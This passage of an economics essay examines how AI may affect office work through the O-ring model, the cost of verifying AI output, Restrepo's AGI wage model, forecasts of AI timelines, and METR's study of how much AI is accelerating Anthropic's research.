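Acemoglu's formula adds up savings task by task, as if the value of one task did not depend on how well someone did the others. The O-ring model assumes the opposite. Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of a job is its maximum value multiplied by the quality of every step:

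value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × q₁₀

Suppose a set of accounts is worth $1,000 to a client if all ten steps are right and nothing otherwise. An accountant who gets each step right 95 percent of the time gets the whole set right about 60 percent of the time, so the accounts are worth $599 on average. If a machine took over one step and got it right only 90 percent of the time, the average would fall to $567, so it seems the firm should not use the machine.

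Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb pointed out in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that the accountant can spend the time she saves on the other nine steps. If this raises their quality from 95 to 96 percent, the accounts are worth $623, more than before, even though the machine is worse at its step than she is. Whether automating one step is profitable therefore depends on how it affects the others, and automating several steps together may be profitable even when automating any one of them alone isn't.

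Automating some steps can also make the remaining human steps more valuable. When people do all ten steps, improving one of them from 95 to 99 percent adds $25 to the value of the accounts. If machines do the other nine perfectly, the same improvement adds $40. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that exposure scores, which simply add up tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

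This fits the evidence from GitHub, where AI greatly increased the amount of code but releases rose much less because other steps held them up. It is less reassuring for an individual accountant, whose pay also depends on how many other people can do the remaining step. The gain also disappears if machines learn that last step. In most jobs, a mistake does less damage than in the model because a reviewer can catch an error in step three before it spoils step ten, but this makes the reviewer's step the important one.

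### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their whole argument on that step. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the first. The second falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience, and because some results take years to appear. Machines will therefore produce more and more work that nobody can afford to check. The two costs sort work into four zones (the examples are illustrations):

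| Zone | Automating it | Checking it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Reconciling a bank account |
| Runaway risk | Cheap | Unaffordable | Tax advice that inspectors may not examine for years |
| Human artisan | Hard | Affordable | An animated advertisement |
| Pure tacit | Hard | Unaffordable | Choosing which research idea to back |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the second zone, because a firm there may profit from work it has not checked. Suppose an agent writes a compliance report for $5 and the client pays $200. A proper check costs $250, so a firm that checks loses $55 on each report. If 2 percent of unchecked reports contain an error that does $20,000 of damage, the average damage is $400 a report. A firm that bears only a quarter of the damage still makes an average of $95 a report, while society as a whole loses $205. Catalini and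 colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms pay for this damage.

They also expect there to be fewer competent checkers. People learn to judge accounts by preparing them, so firms that automate junior work train fewer of the future senior staff who will have to check it. Experts also turn their experience into training data for their replacements, as the former bankers did when they built financial models for OpenAI. The fall in junior hiring is consistent with firms training fewer future senior staff, though remote work may explain much of the fall.

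Company records support the central idea. At one software company, reviewers could not keep up with AI-assisted code, and Anthropic's engineers would need far more hours than there are in a week to read everything their agents write. But the amount of checking doesn't have to grow in proportion to output. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors, she can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, whether the agent processed ten thousand invoices or ten million. Sampling works for invoices because each mistake is small, but a hospital that checked only a sample of its prescriptions could miss a fatal one.

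Firms could also have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when both tend to miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors independently, only 1 percent get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10 percent do and the second check adds nothing. Researchers can test this part of the argument by measuring how closely the errors of different models overlap.

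Catalini and colleagues also expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months of February 2026. Their argument about checking would still apply if the change took twenty years.

### If computing power can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens in the long run if computers can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines. He defines this ability as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work completed is

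X = L + Q/α

L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replicate one unit of a person's work. The model adds labour and computing power, so either can replace the other. Autor and colleagues assumed this only for routine work.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. He suggests that bottleneck work may include energy, logistics and science, and that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. He proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

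Restrepo argues that only supplementary work can remain exclusively human, even if people specialise in whatever they do relatively best, as countries do in trade. The human supply of the work people specialise in would stay fixed while computers produced ever more of everything else. If that work were essential, the shortage would grow until someone used computers for it too.

Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power always has other uses. They settle at

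wage = A × CEU

CEU, or compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replicate the most computationally demanding task a person can do, and A is the output that one unit of computing power produces. Suppose an hour of an accountant's hardest work takes 40 units to replicate, and each unit could produce $2 of output elsewhere. The computing power then costs $80. If computers also do that work, she earns $80 an hour, because employers would not pay her more than the computing power costs and competition between them raises her wage to that level. In supplementary work that computers leave to people, the wage is lower than the replication cost, since otherwise employers would automate the work.

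Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI, but some workers could lose a lot. Under this formula, a highly paid expert could earn much less if her hardest task turned out to need little computing power. Total income also keeps growing with computing power while wages stop growing, so workers' share of income approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. Restrepo discloses that he is on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

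By his own figures, this outcome might be decades away. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would take roughly 80,000 to 8 million times today's capacity. Capacity grew about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2025, and at that rate the increase would take 30 to 40 years. It could come much sooner if capacity grows faster, or if replicating an accountant's work takes far less computing power than a brain uses.

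| Model | Assumption that separates it from the others | What follows for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI saves a modest amount on a small set of tasks, and the savings simply add up | Little change within ten years |
| O-ring | One bad step lowers the value of all the others, and people still do at least one step | The remaining steps can become more valuable |
| Catalini and colleagues | People have to do the checking, and their time for it hardly grows | Pay shifts to those who can check work and accept liability for it |
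| Restrepo | Computers can do all work, and computing power grows without limit | Wages depend on the cost of replicating a skill, and labour's share of income approaches zero |

Catalini and colleagues disagree with Restrepo about checking. If checking is essential and computers can never do it reliably, Restrepo's first assumption fails and human time limits growth, but if they can learn to, the shortage of checkers is temporary.

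### What forecasters mean by a date

To date these outcomes, a forecaster must judge when AI will be able to do the work, and that depends heavily on what "able" means. Suppose she defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. She gives it a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100.

Multiplying her two answers gives a 40 percent chance by 2050. The definition is demanding, because an AI that surpassed nearly every accountant, lawyer and programmer but not the best tenth of psychotherapists would not count. Much office work could be automated decades before an AI meets that definition.

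In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over AI research very soon. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario. On 10 November, all of them forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

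They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that match current progress | February 2027 |

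The methods rely heavily on the same recent data from Anthropic, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Even the most aggressive version of the older model had given current progress a chance of less than 4 percent, so the last method discards nearly all of that model's runs and relies on the unusual ones that remain. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach firm conclusions about why the model was wrong, and that their post was rushed and may contain modelling errors.

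Another forecast from the same year gave a much later date. In METR's *Notes* in February, Thomas Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures model to predict that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. Most of the new evidence since then comes from a study of a single company.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, a blog that quotes the findings at length, the researchers saw computing budgets, internal surveys and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They compared the rate of improvement before and after October 2025 using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many tests.

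Scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' progress at the old rate in one year. METR judged overall that improvement on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that the estimate was 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

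METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in progress, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On that basis, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They consider this a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. For example, if progress depended equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, multiplying labour alone by 1.7 would make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Making progress 1.7 times as fast would take almost three times as much labour.

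Other measures of AI's contribution are weaker. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In July, Kwa (2026) instead used the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and he inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation. The GitHub data are another reason to doubt inferences from the amount of code.

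Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), called the cause of the speed-up commercially sensitive and said publishing it could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify.

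Even the researchers with access to the full data did not settle the matter. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The researchers saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but their view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study and they were not confident in it. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent year look faster.

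### From AI research to office work

METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. This is better evidence of augmentation in AI research than of automation. Neither result carries over directly to an accounting firm, because Anthropic's researchers can run an experiment and measure the result, own the systems their agents work in, and don't need a client's permission to use the data. Even for research work, Naam's comparison of company records with test results gives a reason to doubt that capability scores translate fully into completed tasks.

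Faster AI research could still change office work indirectly, by producing better models sooner. The trend that Mertens and colleagues extrapolated to 2030 allows a rough estimate of the effect. In their data, each year of new models multiplied the odds of success on a text task by about 1.5. At that pace, a 70 percent success rate would rise to 78 percent in a year. If progress were twice as fast, the odds would be multiplied by 2.25 and the success rate would reach 84 percent. The extra six points would matter to a firm that processes thousands of documents, but someone would still have to find the remaining failures.

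Lifland and colleagues expect something larger, because they think AI systems that do AI research will speed up their own improvement and remove the limits of current models. If Patel is right, one such limit is that models do not learn on the job as employees do. An automated researcher that solved this problem would do more for office automation than years of gradual improvement in test scores. The resulting models would still need access to workplaces to learn in, and confidentiality rules and legal responsibilities would still keep AI out of some work. AI that can do all white-collar work could therefore exist for years before it does most of that work.
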